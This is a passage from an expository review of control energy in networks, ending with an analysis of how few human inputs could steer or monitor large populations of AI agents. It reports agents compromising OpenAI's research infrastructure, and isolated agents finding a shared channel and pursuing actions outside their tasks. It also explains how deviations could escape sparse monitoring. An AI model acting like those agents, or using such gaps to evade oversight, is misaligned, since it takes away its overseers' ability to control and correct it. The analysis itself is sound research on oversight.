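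Later work has improved the related theory but hasn't supplied the missing formula. *Lifting Sylvester equations* (2023) extends Beckermann and Townsend's approach to some non-normal matrices and leaves other cases open. Fasi and Hashemi's *Conditioning of solutions to the Sylvester equation* (2026) derives new lower bounds on the ratio of the solution's largest eigenvalue to its smallest, for a class of equations that includes the one for W. Its upper bounds for the Gramian's equation require BBᵀ to have full rank, so they don't apply to a network with few drivers. *Two-term small-time spectral expansions for controllability Gramians* (2026) calculates how every eigenvalue of the Gramian behaves at very short deadlines, again for a single input.

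Simulations suggest that the ratio n/k may not be enough to predict control energy. In *Duality between controllability and observability for target control and estimation in networks* (2024), drivers made up a tenth of the nodes at every network size. The energy needed to steer a chosen share of the nodes still rose on average with size, both in networks with large hubs and in small-world networks, which are rings with some added shortcuts. For full control, the e^(n/k) law alone would predict no such rise, because n/k stayed constant.

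Applying the single-driver formula to a real network raises another problem, which Baggio also lists as future work. A power grid or a brain has only one size, so no one can observe a limiting density for its eigenvalues. An analyst has to estimate a density from the existing network's eigenvalues and assume that a larger version would have the same one. This assumption is mild for a regular structure such as a long line, but it would probably be wrong for a network whose hubs grow as it expands.

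## 2017 to 2026: nonlinear networks, changing links and moving inputs

The calculations so far assume a linear network with fixed links and fixed input nodes. Few real networks meet all three conditions. When links switch on and off, an operator can sometimes reach arbitrary states with far less energy, and in some cases the energy no longer grows exponentially. Moving the inputs from node to node also reduces the energy, but by much less. Most work on nonlinear networks studies an easier task than reaching an arbitrary state, so it hardly tests the exponential law.

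### Links that switch on and off

In *The fundamental advantages of temporal networks* (2016; published in *Science* in 2017), Li, Cornelius and colleagues studied networks whose links come and go, such as those formed by conversations at a conference. They modelled a *temporal network* as a sequence of link patterns, or *snapshots*, on the same nodes. The driver nodes stay the same, and the operator cannot choose the order or timing of the snapshots. The researchers also merged the snapshots into one static network for comparison.

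Their smallest example has three nodes and two links. The top node cannot control the network when both links are always on, but it can when they alternate, because each snapshot lets it reach different states. In data on face-to-face contacts among 113 conference attendees, with a fifth of them as drivers, the temporal network became controllable after 71 snapshots, or about 20 hours. The merged network needed 185 snapshots, collected over two days.

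For a network that starts at rest, the minimum energy still has the form xᵀW⁻¹x, apart from a factor of one half that comes from how the energy is defined. W is now a sum of the snapshots' Gramians, each carried forward through the later snapshots. In a 20-node network with two snapshots, each lasting a millionth of a time unit, the temporal version needed over 130 orders of magnitude less energy than the static one. In a 34-node network of data exchanges between radios, with one driver, the difference was 274 orders of magnitude.

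These differences are large largely because the deadlines are very short. The energy scales as an inverse power of the snapshot length, so when a snapshot lasts a millionth of a time unit, each extra power adds six orders of magnitude. Control can also remain impractical despite a huge saving. To reach a target at distance 1 in one time unit, the static radio network had to follow a path about 10⁶⁴ long. The temporal network's path was 29 orders of magnitude shorter, but still about 10³⁵ long.

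*Control energy scaling in temporal networks* (2017), by the same group, shows how the energy depends on the length of the snapshots. The first and last snapshots largely determine this relation, and only the last one matters if the network starts at rest. The result does not show how energy grows with the number of nodes.

A simple case shows that switching links on and off can end the exponential growth. A hub is the only driver and feeds n leaves through links of weight 1, in continuous time and without decay. If all the links are on at once, this network is not controllable. If each link is instead on alone for 1/n of a time unit, the hub and the connected leaf form a two-node chain, and setting that leaf to 1 and returning the hub to zero takes energy 12n³. Reaching any combination of leaf values whose squares sum to 1, with the hub back at zero, therefore takes at most 12n³. This limit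 grows only as the cube of n and is 12 million for 100 leaves. If every node also decays at rate 1, the limit is at most 7.4 times higher.

This works because the turns get shorter as the network grows. If each turn lasts a full time unit and the nodes decay, the first leaf's value fades exponentially with the number of turns that follow, and the energy again grows exponentially.

The 2013 proof for symmetric networks applies almost unchanged to discrete-time networks whose links change. The bound is the same if every snapshot is symmetric and has no eigenvalue larger than λ in magnitude, because each step still multiplies the length of an earlier input's contribution by at most λ. With 100 nodes, one driver and λ = 0.9, the worst-case energy is at least 2.2 × 10⁸ for any sequence of snapshots. Switching can end the exponential growth in such networks only if enough different link patterns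 occur before the effects of the early inputs fade.

The minimum-energy input also depends on every later snapshot, so the operator has to know them in advance. That is a reasonable assumption for scheduled flights, but not for conversations at a conference.

### Steering by choosing the links

Zhang and Cornelius (2025), in *Tempological Control of Network Dynamics*, steer a network by switching between m given link patterns instead of applying inputs to nodes. A function V measures how far the network is from its target and is zero only at the target. At each moment, the operator activates the pattern that lowers V fastest, or raises it least if none lowers it.

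Zhang and Cornelius tested this by trying to synchronise networks of oscillators in which some links pull oscillators together and others push them apart. They used only link patterns that could not keep the oscillators in step on their own. Networks of ten oscillators therefore never synchronised with a single pattern, but the success rate approached 100 percent when there were enough patterns to choose from.

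In tests with 20 oscillators and ten patterns, success depended little on the starting state, since a given set of patterns usually worked from almost every state or from almost none. More patterns help because each random pattern has some chance of lowering V, so the best of many probably will. At one test state of a 100-node network, the chance that at least one of 500 patterns would lower V was about 97 percent when 80 percent of links pushed oscillators apart, and 19 percent when 90 percent did.

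The control energy here is zero because there is no input. But the operator must be able to reset many links at once, which is far more access than a few driver nodes provide. Synchrony is also an unusually convenient target. When all the oscillators are in step, the links have no effect on them, so synchrony is a possible state under every pattern of links and the operator only has to make it stable. The method changes both the task and the means of control, so it does not change the energy law for a few driver nodes.

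### Inputs that move from node to node

*Heterogeneity of Central Nodes Explains the Benefits of Time-Varying Control Scheduling* (Nozari, Pasqualetti and Cortés, 2016) keeps the links fixed and lets a single input go to a different node at each step. It scores each schedule by the trace of W. Each step contributes separately to the trace, so the best node can be chosen for each step independently. An input with τ steps left to spread should go to the node whose unit pulse produces the largest sum of squared node responses after τ steps. Early inputs therefore go to nodes that influence the whole network, and late ones to nodes that strongly affect their neighbours.

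Moving the input helps only if these are different nodes. Of the 28 real networks in the study, 18 gained nothing. Four gained more than 20 percent: a network of 500 US airports (22 percent), the Little Rock food web (27 percent), the power grid of the western United States (34 percent) and a Florida food web (35 percent).

These gains in the trace do not reliably indicate worst-case energy. Nozari and colleagues expected larger gains on stricter measures, but considered computing those measures numerically infeasible beyond about 15 nodes. Even in their five-node example, the best schedule left some directions very hard to reach.

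The n/k theorem also applies to moving inputs, because its proof depends on the number of inputs at each step and doesn't assume they always go to the same nodes. In the earlier line of 100 nodes, each node passes 0.3 of its value to itself and to each neighbour, and half of the eigenvalues lie between −0.3 and 0.3. The worst-case energy is therefore still at least 1.6 × 10⁵¹, however a single input moves.

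In the half-weight one-way chain, moving the input does not reduce the energy, which remains 4^(n−1). An input moves one link per step, so the one applied n − 1 steps before the deadline is still in the chain at the end only if it entered at the head. By the same reasoning, each later input must also enter at the head if the operator wants to set every node. Nozari and colleagues likewise found no gain on any measure for a five-node one-way chain.

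A moving input also requires a device at every node it may visit, so Nozari and colleagues explain why an operator might not use all the devices at once. A political candidate, for example, can hold only one rally at a time, and magnetic coils used to stimulate the brain interfere with each other. In their model networks, moving the inputs helped less as the number of simultaneous inputs grew.

### Why the linear law holds only near rest

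Near a resting state, a smooth nonlinear network behaves almost linearly, because the terms the linear model leaves out are proportional to the square or higher powers of the deviation. Consider a single node that follows

dx/dt = x − x³ + u.

Without input, the equation dx/dt = x − x³ + u has stable resting states at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. If x = −1 + y, the right-hand side becomes −2y + 3y² − y³ + u. The linear model keeps only −2y + u. At y = 0.01 the missing terms weaken the pull towards the resting state at −1 by about 1.5 percent, but at y = 1 they cancel it entirely.

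The linear model can therefore overestimate or underestimate the energy needed. With no deadline, moving the node from −1 to 1 takes an energy of barely more than 1, because the operator only has to push the node past 0 and it then moves to 1 without help. The linear model gives 16. Moving the node from 1 to 2 takes an energy of 9, whereas the linear model built around 1 gives 4.

The exponential law still describes small enough deviations from rest. But with few drivers, the least-energy route can be a million times longer than the distance to the target. The target may then have to be about a million times closer to rest than the edge of the region where the linear model works. For a larger change, the network leaves that region on the way, and the energy predicted by the linear model may be far too high or far too low. Nozari and colleagues expect moving inputs to help more when nodes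 saturate, since a fixed driver then cannot make the large swings that the linear solution requires, but they did not test this.

### Pushing a network into another resting state

Without input, a stable linear network has only one resting state, but many nonlinear networks have several. An operator may only want to move the network from a bad resting state to a good one. Each resting state has a *basin of attraction*, the set of states from which the network settles into it by itself. The operator therefore only needs to bring the network to some point in the good state's basin.

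Cornelius, Kath and Motter (2013), in *Realistic Control of Network Dynamics*, developed a way to find such a point when only some nodes are accessible and each can change only within limits. Mapping the whole basin would take time exponential in the number of variables, so their method predicts the network's course and finds where it passes closest to the target. It then calculates a small, permitted change to the starting state that would bring the course closer, and repeats these steps until the predicted course ends at the target. The operator then makes the total change all at once. In random test networks where a solution was known to exist, the method always found one.

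The main application by Cornelius and colleagues was a 60-node model of the signals that keep certain white blood cells alive in a rare leukaemia. In the desired resting state, the cells die normally. Previous studies had identified 19 nodes as possible drug targets, so Cornelius and colleagues chose nodes to change only from 31 others. They found a successful change for 67 percent of 10,000 starting states that would have led to cancer. These changes needed an average of 3.4 nodes, and two genes were enough in more than 13 percent of all cases. The results are predictions from the model, not tests on cells.

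They also applied the method to a model of the New England power grid after a short circuit. The generators had lost synchrony and were drifting further apart, although the damaged grid still had a state in which they could run together.

These examples fit Müller and Schuppert's 2011 point that a few inputs can turn one type of cell into another. But they do not measure the control energy, because the method changes node values instantly, and a continuous-time input would need infinite energy to do that. Moving one node by 1 over a short time τ takes an energy of about 1/τ.

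Liu and Barabási warn that if the method uses an imperfect model, the change may send the network into the wrong basin. They add that nobody knows how to choose the accessible nodes to minimise their number or the energy.

### Opposite rankings of nodes

The nodes that matter most for this kind of task may be the ones that linear theory ranks lowest. In *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, Jiang and Lai (2019) compared the ranking of nodes by their importance for the task with the ranking from linear theory, using 43 real networks of plants and pollinators and parts of a yeast gene network.

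For the nonlinear ranking, they started from a model community that had collapsed because its species hardly benefited each other. They held one pollinator species at a fixed abundance and slowly increased the benefit until the whole community recovered. They ranked a species as more important if the recovery came earlier. For the linear ranking, they ignored the real dynamics, drew 1,000 of the smallest possible driver sets and counted how often each node appeared.

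Well-connected species were usually the best for recovery, while poorly connected ones appeared most often in the driver sets. In most networks, species' rankings by recovery and by frequency in the driver sets were negatively correlated. Only one of the 43 networks showed a strong positive correlation, and it had six pollinators. In an 81-gene part of the yeast network, several genes appeared in more than 80 percent of the driver sets even though they could not restore activity.

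This is good evidence against using driver sets to choose which species to protect. The word "irrelevance" in the title claims more than the comparison supports, because the two rankings are for different tasks. A driver set has to make every state reachable, so it includes nodes that the others cannot move independently. A node helps a community recover most when it moves many others in the same direction. Jiang and Lai did not calculate control energy, so their result is not evidence about how fast it grows.

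### Energy when every node follows one orbit

Sendiña-Nadal, Leyva and colleagues (2026), in *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks*, measured the squared inputs in a nonlinear network. They simulated 100 chaotic oscillators with an average of four links each and tried to make all of them follow the same periodic orbit.

Their controllers rely on a property called *flatness*. In a flat system, one measured quantity and its rates of change determine all the other variables and the input needed to follow a given course. Each oscillator in the simulations has three variables. The controller measures one of them, acts on another, and needs no information about the rest of the network.

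They divided the energy by what the same controlled nodes would need without any links between them. This ratio fell markedly as the number of controlled nodes rose from 10 to 40 to 80, because the controllers worked against fewer uncontrolled neighbours. But it stayed fairly close to 1 in most cases, so having few controlled nodes did not raise the energy nearly as much as in linear networks. The energy was lowest when they controlled poorly connected nodes first. When they could control only a few nodes, choosing the hubs gave the most accurate results. The controllers also moved uncontrolled nodes closer to the orbit through the links.

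In an alternative design, the controllers measured only one node of each pair. This halved the number of nodes to measure, but with weak links it could raise the energy more than a hundredfold over the unlinked case, and some oscillators left their normal range.

The energy stays low largely because all the nodes have to do the same thing, and the links help by pulling neighbours together. Steering the nodes to 100 different values at a chosen moment would mean working against that pull. Sendiña-Nadal and colleagues also studied only one network size, so their results do not show how fast the energy grows with network size.

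### Many local inputs

Another approach is to use the many drivers a network needs and make them easier to coordinate. *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks* (Duan, Nishikawa and Motter, 2022) calls a network *localized* if each node interacts strongly with only a small group of others. The paper measures this with an *information distance*, the length of the shortest path between two nodes when stronger links count as shorter. The upper limit on the strength of any direct interaction falls almost exponentially with this distance.

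They defined each node's neighbourhood so that its interactions with nodes outside it are all weaker than 5 percent of its strongest interaction. In all 50 real networks they examined, the average neighbourhood contained less than 5 percent of the nodes, and in nearly 90 percent of the networks they considered, it contained less than 1 percent. Locality this common is not too surprising, since most large networks have few links per node, but the definition also covers networks in which every pair of nodes is linked and most links are weak.

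Locality leads to another version of the distance law. Duan and colleagues proved that the worst-case energy grows at least almost exponentially with the information distance from the drivers to the node farthest from them. With the function they used, increasing that distance from 10 to 20 multiplies the lower bound by more than four million if the number of drivers stays the same. To keep the energy low, every node therefore needs a driver nearby, and their tests used a great many:

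| Network | Nodes | Drivers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random network with hubs | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Generators in the eastern US grid | 3,907 | 2,500 | 64% |
| Cities linked by air travel | 2,290 | 2,200 | 96% |
| Regions of a human brain | 638 | 600 | 94% |

They chose these numbers for testing how to place drivers, and did not show that fewer would fail.

The benefit is less computing and communication. The best response to a disturbance stays close to where the disturbance began, so each driver needs measurements only from its own neighbourhood. The resulting controllers performed almost as well as the best ones designed for the whole network, with orders of magnitude less computation. Duan and colleagues also applied the local rules to nonlinear models of the grid, an epidemic and a brain disease by updating the rules over time. Pasqualetti and colleagues' 2013 cluster scheme had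 made a similar trade-off.

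## 2025 and 2026: what follows when people hold few inputs into AI-mediated systems

Engineers can keep control energy low by installing more drivers, but this is harder when the inputs have to come from people. Companies and governments are giving more of their work to *AI agents*, programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. If the number of agents grows while the number of people directing them stays the same, each person has more nodes to steer. In many networks, this makes the control energy grow exponentially.

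A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found nothing that applies this result to networks of AI agents. The closest matches were an informal argument about people gradually losing influence and some early research, mostly about stability, on language models in control systems.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI tries to seize it. They think these societal systems serve people fairly well today because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 percent of national output and consumer spending about 70 percent, so firms and governments can't neglect workers and customers for long.

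AI could weaken both. A firm that hands decisions to faster and cheaper AI systems gains an advantage over competitors that keep close human oversight. As wages fall, people have less to spend and strikes become less effective. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. These losses reinforce each other, because companies can use their growing wealth to influence law and public opinion. People may stay comfortable while the economy increasingly serves other ends, or, in a worse outcome, AI systems could outcompete them for land and energy and leave them struggling to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop this.

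In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson disputes the economic step in the argument that people will gradually lose power to AI. He argues that people who no longer earn wages can still own capital, have AI systems invest it and tax what those systems earn. While people have the money, they also decide which culture sells. Davidson finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their AI systems were *aligned*, meaning that the systems did what the people they serve want. Those leaders would have truthful advisers and would be few enough to reach an agreement. He expects that power would instead concentrate in a small group, or that misaligned AI would take it. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than those outcomes. He also thinks that handing decisions to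 aligned AI could be good, because it might decide better than people do.

Davidson's point about capital is strong, but it relies on the state to enforce ownership and collect taxes at a time when the state needs its citizens less. Jan Kulveit complains in *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* (2025) that some researchers accept the argument about jobs but then avoid its implications for states and culture, or leave the problem to future aligned AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes a different criticism, that gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

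This dispute is mainly about incentives and ownership. The control-energy results concern only how much input people need to steer a system when they can act on just a few of its parts.

### Control theory and language models

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey, describes how a language model, the text-generating model behind most AI agents, can destabilise a network by changing its set points, link weights or links. A decision may make sense at one node but conflict with decisions elsewhere, and a disturbance may spread before anyone detects it. The survey recommends that the underlying control system guarantee stability and accept the language model's changes only if they preserve that guarantee.

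*Information Diffusion and Preferential Attachment in a Network of Large Language Models* (2025) treats language models as the nodes of a network. It notes that earlier studies of how to control random networks using few inputs dealt mainly with people or physical sensors.

### From agents to driver nodes

To get from the energy theorem to a conclusion about people and AI, one needs five premises:

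1. People, AI agents and the quantities they handle form a network that a stable linear model describes reasonably well.
2. AI agents add nodes to this network.
3. The number of nodes that people set directly stays about the same.
4. The network is close enough to normal that signals do not grow much on their way through it.
5. People need to bring all the nodes, or a number that grows with the network, to values of their choosing.

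The second and third premises imply that the number of nodes per driver, n/k, rises. Together with the other three, they imply that the worst-case energy grows exponentially with n/k. If people hold 100 inputs and the network's largest eigenvalue is 0.9, the lower bound on the worst-case energy is about 1.3 for 1,000 nodes, 5,800 for 5,000 and 2.2 × 10⁸ for 10,000. Because people can supply only limited input, they would lose practical control of some combinations of node values in a large enough network.

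The second premise is the safest. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026), Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suggest that general-purpose AI may arrive as societies of agents rather than as one mind. Until June 2026, agents in OpenAI's research division ran for less total time than people there worked. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The fourth and fifth premises are the most doubtful.

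### If the premises hold

Replacing people could matter even more than adding agents. When people do every job in an organisation, each node has its own driver, because any employee can object or do the work differently. This is one way to express the implicit human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose an organisation keeps its 1,000 jobs but automates most of them. The lower bound is 1.3 if people remain in 100 jobs and 2.2 × 10⁸ if they remain in ten.

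With ten nodes per person, the bound on control energy is too low to constrain anyone, so the early years of automation would give little warning about the later ones. Extra effort would not help much. If people can supply a control energy of one million, the bound allows at most 74 nodes per person, and a million times more energy raises that to only 140.

Choosing better positions for people, or moving them from agent to agent, doesn't remove the bound. The bound gets much worse if the effects of inputs fade quickly. Suppose the network is normal and half of its 10,000 modes shrink by at least half at every step. With 100 inputs, the worst-case energy is at least 2.4 × 10²⁹.

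Even people with enough inputs would see only the agents near them. *Global network control from local information* (2025), which is not about AI, proposes a way to steer a whole network using only information from each driver's neighbourhood. The method avoids inverting the Gramian, but for a given neighbourhood size it still works better when the Gramian is further from singular.

None of this requires any agent to resist, and that is where the theorem best fits the argument that people could lose control gradually. People could also keep their formal authority, as the British monarch still assents to every law without choosing any of them. A manager might have the right to overrule any agent, and some sequence of instructions might bring the agents to any state, but the manager could not supply as much input as that would take.

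The limit on observing a network through a few sensors also applies to human oversight. If 100 people each monitor a different node in a symmetric network of 10,000 nodes with a largest eigenvalue of 0.9, a deviation of length 1,000 can produce readings whose squares add up to less than 0.005 over all time. Agents keep making decisions, so they can keep introducing new deviations that barely affect the readings.

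### When people need only a few totals

The fifth premise may be wrong, because people rarely want to choose a separate value for every part of a system. A government that taxes fuel wants to reduce total emissions and doesn't decide how much each household drives.

Suppose a driver node passes half its value to each of m identical followers, which keep nothing from one step to the next. To set all the followers to 1, the operator applies an input of 2 and waits for it to reach them. This takes an energy of 4, however many followers there are. As with a hub and its leaves, no input can set the followers to different values, but this doesn't hinder an operator who only wants them to act alike.

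Groups of AI agents may resemble this example more than most networks do, because a developer can run thousands of copies of one model with the same instructions. Small individual differences would also have little effect on an average. If each of 10,000 followers misses its target by an independent error of typical size 1, the average misses by only about 0.01, but an error that all the copies share does not average out.

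If people want to set only certain nodes, the lower bound depends only on the number of targets per driver. For 100 people with 1,000 target nodes, it is about 1.3, regardless of the number of agents.

People can also stop many agents at once. On 20 July 2026, after the discovery that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It then restored the service with extra restrictions. In the linear model, this is like returning a stable network to rest, which takes almost no energy given enough time.

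On 7 August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on one class of models, called Astra. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra models for this kind of training and experimentation fell by 59 percent. Allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85 percent of that reduction, so the restriction hardly affected the total.

Totals are also a poor guide when a single agent can do serious harm. If one of 10,000 agents deviates, their average changes by only a ten-thousandth of that deviation, so someone watching the average would probably not notice.

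Holding a total can also take more energy than reaching it. In the example, the followers fall back to zero unless the operator keeps applying an input of 2, which takes 4 units of energy per step, or 4,000 over 1,000 steps. The gradual disempowerment argument is arguably closer to this problem than to the exponential growth of control energy. If competition keeps pulling the economy away from what people want, people have to keep pushing back, however few agents there are. The theorems on minimum energy do not cover this, because they concern the state at one chosen moment.

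### Delegation through a chain of agents

Developers train AI agents to follow instructions, so influence should run mainly from people to the agents that carry out their instructions. Such a network can be strongly non-normal, which weakens the fourth premise.

Suppose a person sets the first agent in a discrete-time one-way chain like the earlier ones, and each link passes on a share w of the signal. Setting the agent L links away to 1 then takes an energy of 1/w^(2L).

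| Share of the signal each link passes on | Energy through four links | Energy through ten links |
|---|---|---|
| 110% | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.3 | 8.2 |
| 70% | 17 | 1,250 |
| 50% | 256 | 1.05 million |

How faithfully agents pass on instructions can matter more than how many agents there are. If each agent directs ten others, four links reach 10,000 agents. If each link passes on 90 percent of the signal it receives, one person could bring all 10,000 to the same value with an energy of 2.3. A chain that amplifies instructions would take even less energy, but it would also amplify misunderstandings.

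Setting every agent separately would still be hard if instructions ran mostly downwards. Suppose the 10,000 nodes form a tree of this depth, and instructions travel down each link four times as strongly as reports travel up. The eigenvector condition number is then at most 16, so the lower bound on the worst-case energy falls by a factor of at most 256. With 100 inputs and a largest eigenvalue of 0.9, that energy is still at least 850,000.

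A more serious objection is that a person can write to one agent at a time, whereas a driver in the model sends the same number to every follower. Writing to one agent amounts to switching on a single link. Suppose a driver with half-weight links addresses m followers in turn, and each follower holds its value afterwards. Setting each follower to either 1 or −1 takes an energy of 4, or 4m in total. The energy then grows only in proportion to the number of followers, and the main constraint is the time needed to address them all. With 100 people and 10,000 agents, each person would have to write 100 messages.

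This works only if the followers hold their values. If they lose a tenth of their value at each step, then by the time the driver has addressed 100 of them, the first has lost almost all of its value. To leave that follower at 1, the driver needs an input of about 68,000 and an energy of 4.6 × 10⁹. An agent that keeps its instructions in a file and rereads them is closer to a follower that holds its value, so the exponential result may not apply to it.

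The third premise depends on whether AI agents can supply inputs on people's behalf. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI system that represents their political interests. A system that reliably did what its owner wanted would act as an extra driver, so the number of drivers could grow with the network. If it drifted from its owner's wishes, it would be another node to steer. Whether n/k rises therefore depends partly on whether AI systems are aligned, which is outside the scope of the energy theorem.

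The theorem's bound also does not depend on who holds the inputs. It is the same whether 100 inputs belong to 100 voters or to one executive, so the theorem cannot be used to distinguish a society that steers its AI systems together from the concentration of power that Davidson expects.

### Committed minorities in groups of agents

Experiments have tested how many agents it takes to steer a whole group. The first, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), used groups of 24 agents, or 48 for one of the four language models. All agents in a group ran on the same model.

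At each step, the program paired two agents at random, and each agent picked one of two letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see only its last few encounters, and its instructions did not mention a wider group. In separate runs, groups that started without a convention settled on one, even with 200 agents. To test how firmly a convention held, the researchers started a group with every agent using the same letter, then introduced a *committed minority* of agents that always chose the other letter. They looked for the smallest minority that made the whole group switch.

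That share ranged from 2 percent with Llama-3-70B to 67 percent with Llama-2-70b, both from Meta. Two percent is one agent in a group of 48, while 67 percent is 16 agents in a group of 24, a majority. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold had been 25 percent. With Llama-3.1-70B, groups abandoned the weaker letter even without any committed agents.

The threshold depends heavily on the direction of the change. Groups tended to prefer one letter even when individual agents showed no preference at the start, and that letter was harder to replace. The bias developed as the agents reacted to their past encounters, so testing one agent at a time would not have predicted it.

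*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to larger groups and four other models, each with at most 32 billion parameters. As groups grew, the threshold settled at a constant share of the group. The researchers then used a mathematical model, already checked against simulations, to calculate large groups' thresholds for switching between eight words for emotions.

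For one pair of words, a group of DeepSeek agents switched from one word to the other when 3 percent of them were committed to the new word, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. For another pair, the group switched in one direction without any committed agents, and no number of them could switch it back. Sometimes the group could reach the target word more easily, or only, by switching to a third word first. But fewer than 10 percent of routes through one intermediate word needed a smaller combined share of committed agents than the direct change.

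These results partly support the idea that a few inputs are enough to steer a network. A single agent can sometimes change a whole group's behavior. The group then stays in its new state because its members reinforce each other, an effect that linear models don't capture.

But a constant percentage threshold means the committed minority has to grow in proportion to the group. One hundred committed agents are 10 percent of a group of 1,000 but only 1 percent of a group of 10,000, which is below even the 3 percent threshold. The n/k theorem also requires the number of drivers to grow in proportion to the number of nodes, but for a different reason.

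People would probably have less influence than the committed agents in the experiments, which take part in about as many encounters as any other agent. A person who responds a tenth as often would presumably have about a tenth of the influence. Attackers could also exploit low thresholds, which Flint and colleagues present mainly as a security weakness.

Choosing one letter for the whole group is also an easy target, much like setting identical followers to the same value. Neither study tested a group on holding many different values at once or measured control energy.

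The thresholds are unlikely to carry over to other systems. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cautions that social simulations with language-model agents are still unreliable, because the agents are inconsistent and biased. This weakens conclusions about human societies more than conclusions about the agents. Still, thresholds in the same simple game ranged from 2 to 67 percent, which suggests that a threshold measured in one model tells us little about another. The models in both studies are also well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

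### Human involvement is not a count of drivers

Google DeepMind found that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in October 2026. DeepMind's report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant overall acceleration of its AI research and notes that people remain involved as parts of the work become automated.

The 88 percent figure is a share of code changes, so it doesn't give the number of driver nodes, though it does suggest that people still do a lot. One person may steer hundreds of changes, or several people may work on the same change. "Steer or contribute" can cover anything from a one-line comment to writing most of the code. The figure could also stay at 88 percent while the number of changes per person rose tenfold.

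Some people counted as drivers may not be drivers. A reviewer who approves whatever an agent proposes responds to the network in a fixed way, so in the model the reviewer is part of the matrix A, like any other link. People act as drivers only to the extent that they make decisions the network does not already determine.

The figures from OpenAI have the same problem. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. A workday of human or agent labour is not equivalent to one node, because a single agent may affect many quantities in a day. If it were, the 3.1 agent workdays per human workday would give about four nodes per driver. With a largest eigenvalue of 0.9, the lower bound would be about 0.4, far too low to limit anyone.

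OpenAI also writes that people still set its research priorities, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what its agents write. This may be more informative than either company's percentages, because if influence runs mostly from the top down, a few inputs at the top have the widest effect.

### What someone would have to measure

Testing the inference in a real organisation would require measurements that no company appears to publish:

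| Quantity in the theory | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Nodes and their state | The quantities that matter at each agent and person, in fixed units |
| Driver nodes | The places where people make independent decisions, and how often they make them |
| Links | How much a change at one agent affects each of the others |
| Decay and amplification | How long the effects of an instruction last, and whether they grow as agents pass it on |
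| Targets | The outcomes that people want to choose separately |
| Available energy | The largest interventions people have the time, money and authority to make |

An organisation could take some of these measurements without mapping every link. It could make a small change at one human input, record how all the agents respond over time, and repeat this for each input. If the network is roughly linear, these responses are enough to calculate the Gramian. To check linearity, the organisation could double the size of the change and see whether the responses double too.

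This method could estimate the energy needed for particular totals, but not the worst case. If measurements are accurate to 1 percent of the strongest response, a response smaller than that can't be distinguished from none. The energy is one over the squared response, so the test can't distinguish between directions that need more than about 10,000 times the energy of the direction that responds most strongly.

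The links may also change during the measurements, sometimes without anyone intending it. Flint and colleagues cite a case in which agents that were supposed to run in isolation found a shared channel. The agents developed conventions within hours and, within days, converged on a course of action outside their assigned tasks.

The most useful experiment would keep the same people and inputs while increasing the number of agents from, say, 1,000 to 10,000, because measurements at a single size can't show how the energy grows. At each size, experimenters would measure the energy needed to move a few important totals and the energy needed to give many agents separate values. If only the energy for separate values rose steeply, people could still steer the system's overall behavior, though not each agent. A steep rise in the energy for the totals would be much stronger evidence that people were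 losing control.
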